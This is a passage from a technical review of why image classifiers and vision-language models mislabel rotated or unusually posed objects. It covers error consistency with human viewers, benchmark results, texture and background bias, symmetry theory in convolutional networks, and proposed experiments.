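For two viewers $i$ and $j$, let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong. Two accurate viewers will agree often even if their errors are unrelated, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are their accuracies, then

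$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A $\kappa$ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that the two viewers fail on exactly the same pictures.

Suppose network A labels 70 of 100 pictures correctly and network B labels 60 correctly. Their chance agreement is $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.54$. If both are right on 55 pictures and both are wrong on 25, they agree on 80%, so $\kappa = (0.80 - 0.54)/0.46 \approx 0.57$. Suppose a person also labels 70 pictures correctly, and the person and network A are both right on 51 and both wrong on 11. They agree on 62%, while chance agreement is 58%, so $\kappa = 0.04/0.42 \approx 0.10$. The person and network A are equally accurate but mostly fail on different pictures.

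To calculate $\kappa$ for people, the researchers combined the twelve observers in the 40 ms condition into four groups of three, so that each group had seen every rotated picture once. The five classifiers' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with those of the human groups ($p$ = 0.0004). That $p$-value is too low, because the test treated 30 pairs as independent even though each classifier appears in eight of them.

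Guessing could also lower the agreement between people and networks. At 40 ms, people were probably guessing on more than half of the rotated objects, and random guesses don't correlate with anyone's errors. Consistent with this, Ollikka and colleagues found that people's errors were less predictable overall. But guessing doesn't easily explain another of their results. The five classifiers were 26 points less accurate on the pictures that Noisy Student had failed on, while people showed no significant difference at either the shortest or the longest viewing time. If those pictures were also hard for people, guessing would have shrunk the difference but not removed it.

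People and networks sometimes failed on different images. Networks labelled a stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because of its thin legs, but most people recognised it even at 40 ms. People had trouble with a jellyfish, which has roughly the shape and colour of a lampshade, while the networks recognised it. People also often missed objects seen end-on, such as the corkscrew and the violin, and objects with a distinctive part hidden, such as a watch whose face was out of view.

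*4MT-VLM (2026)* reports a similar pattern for newer models on a different task. It tested whether 16 vision-language models could find a scene again among several options, often from a new viewpoint. Error consistency averaged 0.18 between models and 0.05 between models and people.

Much of that difference may come from the gap in accuracy, though. People were right in 86% of trials and the models in about 30%, averaged over five changes of viewpoint. With accuracies that far apart, people and models can be both right or both wrong on at most 44% of trials, which limits $\kappa$ to about 0.13 even if the same images are hard for both. The comparison at 40 ms doesn't have this problem, because people and classifiers had nearly the same accuracy.

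### Why people might need more time

Ollikka and colleagues suggest several reasons why a longer look helps people recognize rotated objects. One is that the brain may simply be collecting more evidence. Coarse and fine details reach the visual areas at different times, and the signals are noisy, so a longer look gives more complete and reliable information.

Feedback within the visual system could also help explain why accuracy rose from 69.8% when people saw the picture for 40 ms to 88.4% when they saw it for 150 ms. Earlier studies suggest that for about the first 80 ms, information flows mainly forward from the eye through successive visual areas, and that later areas then begin sending signals back to earlier ones. Masks seem to disrupt this feedback, so people may have lost it at 40 ms but been able to use some of it at 150 ms.

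The visual system also exchanges signals with other parts of the brain, including those that direct the eyes from one part of an object to another. Researchers think these exchanges start at least 150 ms after the first glance. They could therefore help explain the further gain when people have unlimited time, but not the improvement between 40 and 150 ms.

The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and feedback may be how the brain collects evidence. The researchers also cite a 1985 study by Pierre Jolicoeur, in which the time people took to name a sketch of an everyday object grew in proportion to its angle from upright. This suggests a process that takes longer the further an object is turned, but doesn't identify it.

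A picture passes through the five classifiers' layers only once, so they have no equivalent of a person's longer look. *AdaLoop* (Han, Lu and colleagues, 2026) approximated a longer look in three vision-language models by running the picture repeatedly through some of the vision layers, with the question guiding each pass. On puzzles such as mazes and counting, this raised accuracy by 2.8 to 4.6 points over a single pass through similarly modified layers. The result makes feedback a more plausible remedy, but the puzzles don't involve recognising rotated objects.

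### Why other studies found the gap closing

These results seem to conflict with *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), in which Robert Geirhos and colleagues found networks catching up with people on many kinds of out-of-distribution images. Ollikka and colleagues point to two differences between the studies. The earlier study used distortions such as blur, altered colours and changed style, which mostly affect local texture, whereas rotating an object in depth changes its overall shape in the image. The earlier study also showed people each image for only 200 ms, followed by a mask.

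The kind of change to the image probably matters more than how long people can look at it. With even less time, 150 ms, people were still 21 points ahead of the classifiers on rotated objects. Networks could therefore match people on blurred pictures of upright objects and still do much worse than people on sharp pictures of tipped-over ones.

When scores are close, a time limit can still affect whether people or models come out ahead. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people and 20 vision-language models on questions about pictures from ten benchmarks. People got 66.9% right when they saw each picture for 80 ms and read the question afterwards, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they wanted. Thirteen of the models beat the lower human score, but only six beat the higher one. The researchers also reviewed 101 reports introducing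 such benchmarks. About half gave no human score, and only one stated a time limit for its human participants.

Kang and colleagues found that vision-language models that generate text tended to miss the same questions as people who had viewed the images at their own pace, more often than the models' accuracy would predict. This was clearest for the more accurate models. Models such as CLIP, which encode the image without reference to the question, had errors that overlapped most with those of people who had only glimpsed it, but accuracy alone could explain about as much overlap. The finding that networks fail differently from people may therefore not hold for every kind of model or task, and these questions covered much more than naming objects.

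### Vision-language models in 2024

Ollikka and colleagues also gave their 147 pictures to seven vision-language models. All have since had several generations of successors, so their scores are of historical interest. The last column shows how far each model's accuracy dropped from the rotated pictures that Noisy Student had recognised to those it had not.

| Model | Upright | Rotated | Loss on Noisy Student's failures |
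|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% | 4.7 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% | 2.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% | 18 points |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% | – |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% | 17 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% | 32 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% | 2.4 points |

Gemini 1.5 Flash was about as accurate as people with unlimited time. They differed by 1.2 points, or roughly one picture, and small changes in the wording of the question had a larger effect. On the pictures that Noisy Student failed on, rewording the question lowered Gemini's accuracy from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%. Swapping the order of the two labels made no difference.

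Claude 3 Opus scored below the 50% expected from guessing. This may be partly because the researchers counted any answer other than the two labels as wrong. The wrong label was also often plausible.

Nobody outside Google knows why Gemini did so well. Its training data may have included more rotated objects, or even pictures of these 3D models, which were available online. Seeing the two labels may also have helped. A person unsure about a picture can look at it again with "stretcher" and "matchstick" in mind, and a chat model can use the labels similarly. The classifiers couldn't, because they scored all 1,000 classes before the researchers compared the scores for the two labels. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet also received both labels and did worse than the average classifier, so having the labels isn't enough to do well.

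### Newer tests of everyday vision

Several benchmarks from late 2026 use questions that people find easy and models still get wrong. They test a much wider range of perception and reasoning than naming a turned object requires. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes questions on subjects such as counts, charts, text and crossing lines. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests understanding of what a picture or video implies, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines elementary questions about pictures with others about text and arithmetic.

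| Benchmark | Questions | Rule for including a question | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | 2,876 | Three people all answered correctly, and current models didn't reliably solve it | 65.6% (GPT-6 Astra, best of three tries) |
| Guo and colleagues | 522 | Reviewers agreed on the answer, which isn't directly visible | 53.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Kelly and colleagues | 544 | Easy for people, and built from a question that at least one model had failed | 96–98% on a single try (top five models) |

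As with ImageNet-A, Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered well, so the best model's 65.6% is its score on the harder questions that remained. It doesn't show that the model fails on a third of all easy pictures. Text, charts and other structured material also make up 70.9% of the questions. GPT-6 Astra and Qwen-3.8-Max both scored 90% on the small "basic recognition" group, part of the category for understanding what a picture shows.

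People scored 93.1% on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, nearly 40 points above the best model. One of its eleven subdomains contains questions about a scene from an unfamiliar perspective. It belongs to a group on physical and spatial reasoning, where people scored 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra 53.6%. But Guo and colleagues excluded questions that only require recognising something visible, so a model could name every object correctly and still do badly. Even so, when they sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause, they attributed about 20% to misidentifying an object, a person or a person's role.

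Kelly and colleagues also tested consistency, and the five best models averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every closely related version of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark. Ollikka and colleagues measured accuracy on individual pictures, which is more lenient than requiring a model to be right about the same object in every one of several similar poses.

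### Tests with turned objects since 2024

In *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 vision-language models to name objects from 90 classes, using a program to vary each object's position, size, orientation or background. When orientation varied, GPT-4o did best, with 29.8% correct, followed by Molmo-7B-D with 26.2%. Most of the others scored below 10%.

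The same GPT-4o family had scored 84.8% on rotated objects when it had two labels to choose from. The lower figure seems to reflect the difficulty of the basic task more than the rotation. GPT-4o did almost as badly when the object's position (31.5%) or size (31.9%) varied instead. It also received the full 100 for robustness to orientation, a score that combines how steady its accuracy was with how little its answers changed, which suggests that it was about equally inaccurate at every angle.

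Fan and colleagues traced part of the difficulty for some of the open models to the layers that convert the vision encoder's output into a form the language model can use. In LLaVA 1.5, a simple classifier identified 44.2% of the objects when trained on the encoder's output, but only 3.2% when trained on the output of those connecting layers. In Qwen2-VL, accuracy instead rose from 44.6% to 65.9% between the two. A chat model can therefore fail to name an object even when its vision encoder has extracted enough information to identify it.

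The strongest results for more recent models come from matching pictures rather than naming them. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* tested whether models could tell if one picture was a rotated version of another. With photographs rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, GPT-5.2 was right 99.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 92.7%. On sketches of the same kinds of object, they scored 92.3% and 86.5%. Qwen3-VL-8B scored about 50% on the photographs because it answered "no" for nearly every pair.

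A model can match two photographs without knowing what they show, so these scores don't measure how well models name what is in a photograph. The photographs were also rotated only in the picture plane, not in depth. Still, a model could hardly have scored 99.5% if it couldn't relate a photograph to its upside-down copy.

Smaller open models lose accuracy on upside-down pictures. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked nine of them what 68 pictures showed in each orientation. Accuracy was 56–75% on the originals and 41–59% on the turned versions, and each model lost 12 to 19 points. The researchers chose pictures that can change meaning when turned, such as drawings that show one thing upright and another upside down. Some of the loss may therefore come from the second meaning being harder to see, rather than from the unfamiliar orientation.

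The same models did much worse, getting 9% to 26% right, when they had to work out what a picture would show if rotated 180 degrees, without seeing the rotated version. People may use something like this mental rotation to recognise a tipped-over object, but a model that has learned what tipped-over objects look like can recognise them without it.

Larger models also have trouble reasoning about rotation. *Rotated, but How Far? (2026)* reports that 12 models averaged 87.8% accuracy at telling whether an object had turned in depth, but were poor at judging how far it had turned. In the scene-matching test of *4MT-VLM*, GPT-5.6 Luna was right every time when the viewpoint stayed the same, but 10% of the time when it moved by 135 degrees. People were right in 85% of those trials.

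Naming a turned object requires neither skill. The best current models are probably about as good as people at choosing the right name for a single turned object on a plain background. Gemini reached that level in 2024, and GPT-5.2's matching scores suggest that rotating a photograph in-plane causes few difficulties. It is less certain that models match people when the object is also small or surrounded by clutter, and none of these tests examines closed or folded objects separately.

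Ollikka and colleagues released their pictures and code, so researchers could repeat the test on current models with little effort. New renderings would be safer than the originals, which may now be in training data. Researchers could also ask people and models to name each object in several nearby poses, without offering two labels. That would show whether a model that recognises a canoe standing on end can do so reliably, or only when the other label is a very different object, such as a toaster.

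## Why do these networks fail?

People choose the right name for nearly all the tipped-over objects that ImageNet classifiers get wrong, so the pictures contain enough information to identify the objects. Researchers have offered four explanations. The training photographs may include too few unusual views. The networks may rely on texture and small details more than on overall shape, or on the background more than on the object. Finally, what a network learns about the views of one class may not carry over to other classes.

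The evidence best supports a combination of two causes. The training images lack some views of objects, and the networks don't apply what they learn about one class well to others. Reliance on the background adds errors in real scenes but can't explain failures on plain backgrounds. Later experiments have weakened the claim about texture.

### Missing views

A classifier isn't directly trained to recognize objects from views missing from its training pictures. If no school bus picture shows the underside, the classifier can score that view highest for any class whose pictures contain similar patterns.

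Alcorn and colleagues checked whether ImageNet contained the poses that their classifier mislabelled. They randomly selected renderings of these poses and, for each, searched the roughly 1,300 training pictures of the same class for the five most similar. To measure similarity, they ran every picture through AlexNet and compared the outputs of one of its last layers. For objects such as a mobile phone, a school bus and a garbage truck, they found no photograph that resembled the mislabelled pose.

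This supports the explanation, but the search could have missed a matching photograph. AlexNet mislabels nearly all such poses, so its outputs for two upside-down buses may differ greatly. The renderings also had a plain grey background, which would make them less similar to any photograph. A person could look through 1,300 pictures in an hour or two and answer more reliably.

Nobody seems to have published a count of poses across ImageNet's classes and compared it with the classifiers' errors. Ma and colleagues' pose records would make this possible for rigid objects. In *FOCUS*, Kattakinda and Feizi (2022) made a similar count for settings by training a network to recognise the weather and running it on all of ImageNet's training photographs. It labelled only 4,850 (0.4%) as showing rain and 3,773 (0.3%) as showing snowfall. These counts are rough, because the network's weather labels matched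 people's only 71% of the time. If it mislabelled just 0.3% of the dry pictures as rainy, those errors would account for most of the 4,850.

If classifiers fail because their training data lacks some views, they should be most accurate from the angles photographers favour and should rarely mislabel objects that look the same from every side. Alcorn and colleagues' renderings roughly fit both predictions, since correct answers clustered around certain angles and the classifier rarely mislabelled soccer balls. The explanation also fits the large gains from bigger training sets.

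The uneven mix of views in the training data doesn't explain why a label can change when a picture moves by one pixel, or why small camera movements still caused errors in networks trained on evenly spread views.

### Texture and local detail

A network could also fail because it learned the wrong features from the views it was trained on. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* with 1,280 pictures from 16 categories, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. They made the pictures with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the colours and patterns of another. ResNet-50 labelled a picture of a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" with a probability of 64%.

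Let $n_s$ be the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture. The shape bias is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

It was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50. Three other networks scored between 17.2% (VGG-16) and 42.9% (AlexNet).

Training on ImageNet may lead networks to rely on texture because small patches are often enough to identify the class. Geirhos and colleagues cite a modified ResNet-50 that can only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels and has no information about how they fit together. It reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The researchers then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. When trained and tested on these pictures, the patch network reached only 10.0%, while the ordinary ResNet-50 reached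 79.0%. This training also raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81%, so the architecture can use shape if the training pictures require it.

Later researchers found problems with the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, identify three:

- The "texture" often included colours and pieces of outline from the second object.
- It covered the background as well as the object, which gave the texture class more of the picture.
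- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They chose pictures from the same 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. They smoothed away texture with a filter that kept edges. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and disrupted local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid.

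| Change to the picture | Share of original accuracy that ResNet-50 kept |
|---|---|
| Texture smoothed | 80% |
| 3 × 3 pieces shuffled | 83% |
| 6 × 6 pieces shuffled | 28% |

People kept 76% of their accuracy with the 6 × 6 grid. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%, so the weakness comes partly from the training method.

The pieces are about 75 pixels wide in the coarser grid and 37 in the finer one. ResNet-50 therefore seems to depend more on structures between those two sizes, such as a wheel or a face, than on fine texture or the whole outline. But the finer grid also creates more false edges, which could cause errors by themselves. The 80% figure for texture may also be too high, because in a separate check a nearly identical filter left about half of the measured texture in place.

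Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the original mixed pictures are hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could choose any of the 1,000 classes, their answers matched the shape only 4% of the time and the texture 21%. Shape bias is calculated from only these two kinds of answer, so a network that matches the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% would have the same shape bias as one that scores 80% and 20%.

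Kim and colleagues' test shows shapes and textures in separate pictures that people recognise easily. For each picture, a network scores 1 if it ranks the correct class first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. Texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the older pictures. But the new figure measures how well the network uses each kind of information alone, not which kind it relies on when they conflict. It also depends on the choice of 20 categories, half picked for their shapes and half for their textures.

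Even a strong texture bias would not explain failures on unusual views well. A dog's fur has the same texture when the dog lies upside down, so a network that relied on texture alone should do well on animals in unusual poses. But in Alcorn and colleagues' random poses, accuracy was 7.4% for the tiger cat, 9.6% for the German shepherd and 13.3% for the bald eagle. All three are very low, though above the median of 3.09%.

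Reliance on medium-sized parts fits these failures better. Tipping a bus over can hide its headlights and doors, and an in-plane rotation changes the direction of every edge in those parts. But none of these experiments turned an object, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their shapes may not capture 3D geometry or the effects of viewpoint. Relying more on the outline wouldn't necessarily help, because a bus seen from below has an unfamiliar outline.

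### Background

In pictures, boats usually appear on water and buses on roads, so the surroundings help predict the label. A network trained on such pictures can learn to use the surroundings as evidence, and may then fail when an object appears somewhere else.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how much classifiers rely on backgrounds by cutting objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They grouped the pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, vehicle and insect. Networks trained on the backgrounds alone labelled roughly 40% to 50% of the ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing.

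The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on the full ImageNet.

| Test picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% |

The 6-point difference between the last two rows is the effect of a misleading background. This gap ranged from 6 to 14 points across the five ImageNet-trained networks in the study and tended to be smaller for the more accurate networks. Cutting and pasting hurt ResNet-50 more than the misleading backgrounds did, lowering its accuracy by about 14 points even when the new background came from the right class.

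Error rates are much higher when only the worst background for each object counts. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier name the background's class. Because they tried each object on many backgrounds, this doesn't mean that an unfamiliar background causes an error 87.5% of the time. If each background caused this error for a separately chosen random 1% of objects, about 207 backgrounds would be enough to reach 87.5%. Some backgrounds caused it much more often, though, and the most misleading insect background made a network answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that weren't insects.

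Xiao and colleagues estimate that a network needs the background to classify about 35% of the pictures correctly. They counted pictures that the network labelled correctly in their original form but incorrectly when the object was on a random background. The figure is probably too high, since damage from cutting and pasting the object would also cause such errors.

Kattakinda and Feizi avoided the pasting problem by collecting about 21,000 real photographs of ten kinds of object. They searched the web for phrases such as "ship on grass" and had workers check the results. All eight networks they tested were less accurate in uncommon settings, with drops ranging from 21.6 points for CLIP to 29.8 for a ResNet.

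ResNet-50 scored 20 points lower on objects in uncommon locations, 23 points lower in uncommon weather and 9 points lower at night. The background may not explain all of these drops. Snow and fog can hide the object itself, and a plane on water is often a seaplane, which looks different from an airliner. Some of the errors are also debatable. For example, ResNet-50 labelled a plane on water "seashore", which is an ImageNet class and might describe part of the scene.

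Networks fail to recognise tipped-over objects even against a plain background, so background can't be the main cause of their failures on unusual views. Alcorn and colleagues rendered their random poses on grey, and Ollikka and colleagues used no background. The lack of scenery alone can't explain those errors, because Inception-v3 recognised most of Alcorn and colleagues' ordinary views on plain white.

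Background probably matters more in real photographs. Suitable backgrounds helped most of Abbas and Deny's networks recognize objects in unusual poses, but in a real photograph the background can be unusual too, as when a chair is lying on a bathroom floor.

### Why convolution does not handle rotation

The remaining explanation starts from what the architecture guarantees before any training. For a shift $T$ and a convolutional layer $c$, the output moves along with the picture, except near the edges:

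$$c(Tx) = T\,c(x)$$

If the network then averages each filter's output over all positions, the location drops out and the final answer stays the same.

*On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) works out which guarantees hold for simple convolutional networks, assuming that the network doesn't subsample and that anything shifted off one side of the image reappears on the other.

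| How the network combines positions at the end | Same answer after a shift? | Same answer after a quarter turn? |
|---|---|---|
| A separate weight for each position | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| An average over all positions | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

Even networks that average over positions handle shifts only approximately, as Azulay and Weiss found with one-pixel movements. This is because real networks subsample, and objects get cut off at the edge of the frame.

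An in-plane rotation keeps the same surfaces in view, so designers can build some tolerance to it into a network by applying each filter in several orientations. This doesn't work for rotation in depth, which brings new surfaces into view. A photograph of the front of a bus doesn't show the colour of its roof, and two buses with identical fronts can have different roofs, so no fixed operation on the photograph can produce the view from above. A network has to learn from examples how the different views of an object are related.

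### Views learned from other objects

Ideally, a network wouldn't need examples of every class from every side. If it had learned what many kinds of car look like from the front and the side, it might recognise a new model from the side after training only on pictures of its front.

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, tested this by arranging pictures in a grid with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. One dataset has rendered street scenes with five car models, each seen from five ranges of angles. Another has photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle from six directions.

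The researchers set aside one combination in each row and column for testing. They then trained networks from scratch on some of the remaining combinations. They kept the total number of pictures fixed, so training on more combinations meant using fewer pictures of each. The networks had to name both the category and the viewpoint, and the score combined the two accuracies.

With the number of pictures held constant, training on more combinations of category and viewpoint substantially improved the score on combinations left out of training, although it slightly lowered the score on new pictures of the familiar ones. Madan and colleagues checked that the improvement wasn't just because the training angles were closer to the test angles. Some knowledge of viewpoint therefore carries over between categories.

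They also found that two separate networks, one for category and one for viewpoint, did much better on unseen combinations than a single network with shared layers. To explain this, they measured how the networks' individual units, or neurons, respond. A useful neuron for recognising a Ford Thunderbird responds more to it than to other cars, and equally from every side. Let $\hat a$ be a neuron's average activity for its preferred category and $\bar a$ its average for the others. The selectivity $S$, invariance $I$ and combined score $\Gamma$ are

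$$S = \frac{\hat a - \bar a}{\hat a + \bar a}, \qquad I = 1 - (a_{\max} - a_{\min}), \qquad \Gamma = \sqrt{S\,I}$$

where $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$ are its highest and lowest activity for the preferred category across viewpoints.

Suppose a neuron has activity 1 for the Thunderbird from all five angles and 0.25 for every other car. Its selectivity is $S = 0.6$ and its invariance to viewing angle is $I = 1$, so their geometric mean is $\Gamma \approx 0.77$. A second neuron has activity 1 for the Thunderbird from the front and 0 for everything else. It is perfectly selective ($S = 1$), but $I = 0$ and so $\Gamma = 0$, and it would not help identify a Thunderbird seen from the side. Networks with higher scores of this kind did better on unseen combinations of car and angle.

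All the cars in this experiment are upright, and the camera moves through a quarter circle around them. The results suggest that ImageNet's variety helps networks with unseen side views, but they don't show that a network could learn to recognise tipped-over cannons from pictures of tipped-over chairs. When Alcorn and colleagues retrained a network on hard poses, the benefit barely carried over even to other objects of the same class.

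### When can a network learn a symmetry?

A symmetry here is a transformation that changes a picture but not its correct label, such as turning a chair upside down. Perin and Deny ask whether a network can learn a symmetry from some classes and apply it to another. They rotated handwritten digits to eight angles and trained networks on every combination of digit and angle except one digit in its upright position. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did well on new pictures of the combinations they had trained on. They did much worse on the missing upright digit, and training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help.

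Their theory explains this for networks with infinitely wide layers. Training such a network amounts to comparing each new picture with the training pictures, using a measure of similarity called a kernel. The architecture fixes the kernel before training starts. The prediction is a weighted sum of similarities

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i)$$

with the weights $\alpha_i$ chosen so that the network gives the right answer for every training picture $x_i$.

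A small example uses four pictures, a 4 and a 7 each shown upright and upside down. Pictures of the 4 have the label +1, and pictures of the 7 have the label −1. Let $a$ be the similarity between the two pictures of the same digit, and $b$ the similarity between any picture of the 4 and any picture of the 7. Each picture has a similarity of 1 to itself. The network trains on every picture except the upright 4, which it classifies correctly if its prediction is above 0.

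If the pictures alternate between the digits, each row of their table of similarities is the previous row shifted by one place. A Fourier transform then splits the table into four frequencies, with strengths

$$1+a+2b, \qquad 1-a, \qquad 1-a, \qquad 1+a-2b$$

The last is the highest frequency, which measures how sharply the kernel separates the two digits. Perin and Deny prove that the error on the missing picture is

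$$\varepsilon = \frac{\lambda_{\text{highest}}^{-1}}{\text{average of all } \lambda^{-1}}$$

where the $\lambda$ are these strengths. The prediction for the upright 4 is $1 - \varepsilon$.

If the upright 4 resembles the upside-down 4 more than it resembles a 7, with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$, the error is 0.67 and the prediction is 0.33, so the network classifies it correctly. If the similarities are swapped, with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$, the error is 2.51 and the prediction is −1.51, so the network misclassifies the upright 4 as a 7.

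We can also work out what the network gains from training on both orientations of the 7 by leaving out the upside-down 7 and solving for the weights again.

| Similarities | Prediction with only the upright 7 in training | Prediction with both 7s in training |
|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.2$ | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| $a = 0.2$, $b = 0.5$ | −0.60 | −1.51 |

The extra 7 makes the prediction worse in both cases. A person might infer from it that turning a digit over doesn't change its name, but for the network it is only another picture that partly resembles the upright 4 and has a different label.

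The exception is a kernel that treats both orientations as identical, so that $a = 1$. Two of the strengths are then 0, so their inverses are infinite and the error falls to 0. Averaging over positions has the same effect for shifts.

As Perin and Deny added more rotation angles to the training set, accuracy on the missing digit rose gradually, with no sudden jump to suggest that the network had learned the symmetry itself. The theory explains this too, because a missing view is easy to fill in when it lies between two very similar ones. This gradual improvement would help to explain why classifiers need so many pictures to cope with unusual views.

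The theory has important limits. It assumes a fixed kernel, but real networks change their features during training, and Madan and colleagues' specialised neurons may be an example of useful change. Perin and Deny didn't test ImageNet or objects rotated in depth, and they say other networks might learn symmetries that the ones they tested didn't. On pairs of rotated digits, a network that averaged over positions had surprisingly low errors, although nothing guaranteed this. ResNets end with the same kind of averaging, so the theory may underestimate how well they classify images rotated in-plane.

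### Which explanations extend to changes of state?

Nobody seems to have tested any of these explanations directly on closed, folded or crumpled objects. Just as ImageNet may lack some views of an object, it may lack some of the object's states. If it has few rolled umbrellas, training does little to connect a thin rod of fabric with the label "umbrella". As with poses, checking this would require counting the training pictures, which would be easy for a class like umbrellas.

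If networks rely on medium-sized parts, they should do worse on collapsed objects than on folded ones whose parts are still visible. Folding a chair moves its legs and seat closer together but leaves them recognisable, a little like shuffling a picture in large pieces, which ResNet-50 tolerated well. Crumpling a shirt breaks up the collar and sleeves, which is more like shuffling a picture in small pieces. A network that relied mainly on texture would instead do better on collapsed objects, since a crumpled shirt keeps its fabric.

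Background could add to the errors, because people often keep unused objects in cupboards, bags and hallways. A photo of a rolled umbrella on a hallway floor, for example, lacks the rain and the street that appear in many photos of open umbrellas.

The theory of symmetries is harder to extend. Rotations form a mathematical group, in which one rotation followed by another is also a rotation, and every rotation has an opposite that undoes it. The same rotations apply to every rigid object, so a network could in principle learn about them from chairs and use what it learned on cannons.

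Changes of state have no such common structure. A laptop lid swings through a limited angle, so it can't be opened by 90 degrees three times in a row. An umbrella closes differently from a laptop, and a shirt can crumple in countless ways that have no equivalent in either. Smaller groups of objects, such as those with one hinge, may share a structure, but a network couldn't learn a single rule for all changes of state. The earlier experiments by Gouidis and colleagues fit this, since their detector could apply "open" and "closed" to a new kind of object mainly when it looked like the kind the detector had learned from.

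Perin and Deny's simple error formula assumes that the transformations form a group, but the comparison of similarities behind it doesn't depend on that assumption. A very wide network would still classify a rolled umbrella by its similarity to the training pictures. If the umbrella is closer to crutches than to open umbrellas under the network's kernel, the network will probably misclassify it, and training pictures of open and closed laptops won't correct the error.

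### Experiments that separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about what should help a network to recognise a tipped-over object.

| Change | Missing views | Texture or local detail | Background | No carry-over between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the object on a plain background | Little help | Little help | Large help | Little help |
| Keep the pose but replace the object's texture | Little effect | Large effect if texture matters | Little effect | Little effect |
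| Add tipped-over objects from other classes to the training set | Helps if networks can generalise across classes | Little help | Little help | Little help |
| Add tipped-over objects from the same class | Large help | Some help | Little help | Large help |

Tests with renderings on plain backgrounds have already answered the question in the first row, at least for isolated objects. The same 3D models would make it easy to replace textures, but the new textures should not come from any particular class, or they would add misleading evidence.

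Adding tipped-over objects from other classes is the most informative test, because it separates a lack of pictures from a failure to generalise. Madan and colleagues' grid does this for upright cars and toys, and Perin and Deny's digits do it for rotation in the picture plane. For ImageNet, researchers could train three networks. Network A would use the ordinary pictures, B would also have tipped-over objects from half the classes, and C would have them from all the classes, with B and C using the same number of extra pictures. The test would use new tipped-over objects from the half that B lacked. The share of the benefit that carries over is

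$$r = \frac{\text{acc}_B - \text{acc}_A}{\text{acc}_C - \text{acc}_A}$$

If the three networks scored 40%, 46% and 70%, $r$ would be 0.2, and most of the failure would remain until the training data included unusual views of each class. An $r$ near 1 would mean that a network could learn to recognize tipped-over cannons from images of tipped-over chairs and kettles. Repeating the test with the two halves swapped would reduce the risk that the result depends on one half being easier.

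The same design would work for states. The extra pictures could show closed laptops, folded chairs and shut accordions, and the test could use rolled umbrellas. These objects close in very different ways, so if networks learn transformations, $r$ should be lower for states than for rotations. If they only compare pictures by similarity, $r$ should be about equally low for both.

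## Can training make a classifier robust to unusual views?

Training on difficult views greatly improves accuracy on renderings of new objects but has so far helped much less on real photographs. In the clearest test, a ResNet-50's accuracy on the hardest views of objects it hadn't trained on rose from 9% to 60%, with no loss on ordinary pictures. On ObjectNet's real photographs, the same training added only 1.5 percentage points. Building knowledge of three-dimensional space into a network might work better, but researchers have mostly tested that idea on handwritten digits, cube figures and shape matching rather than on naming everyday objects.

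### Rotating the training pictures

The simplest remedy needs no 3D knowledge. The training program turns each picture by a random angle $\theta$, which moves the pixel at $(u, v)$, measured from the centre, to

$$(u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta,\;\; u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta)$$

Rotating a side-view photograph of a kettle can show the network that side at any tilt, but not the kettle's base.

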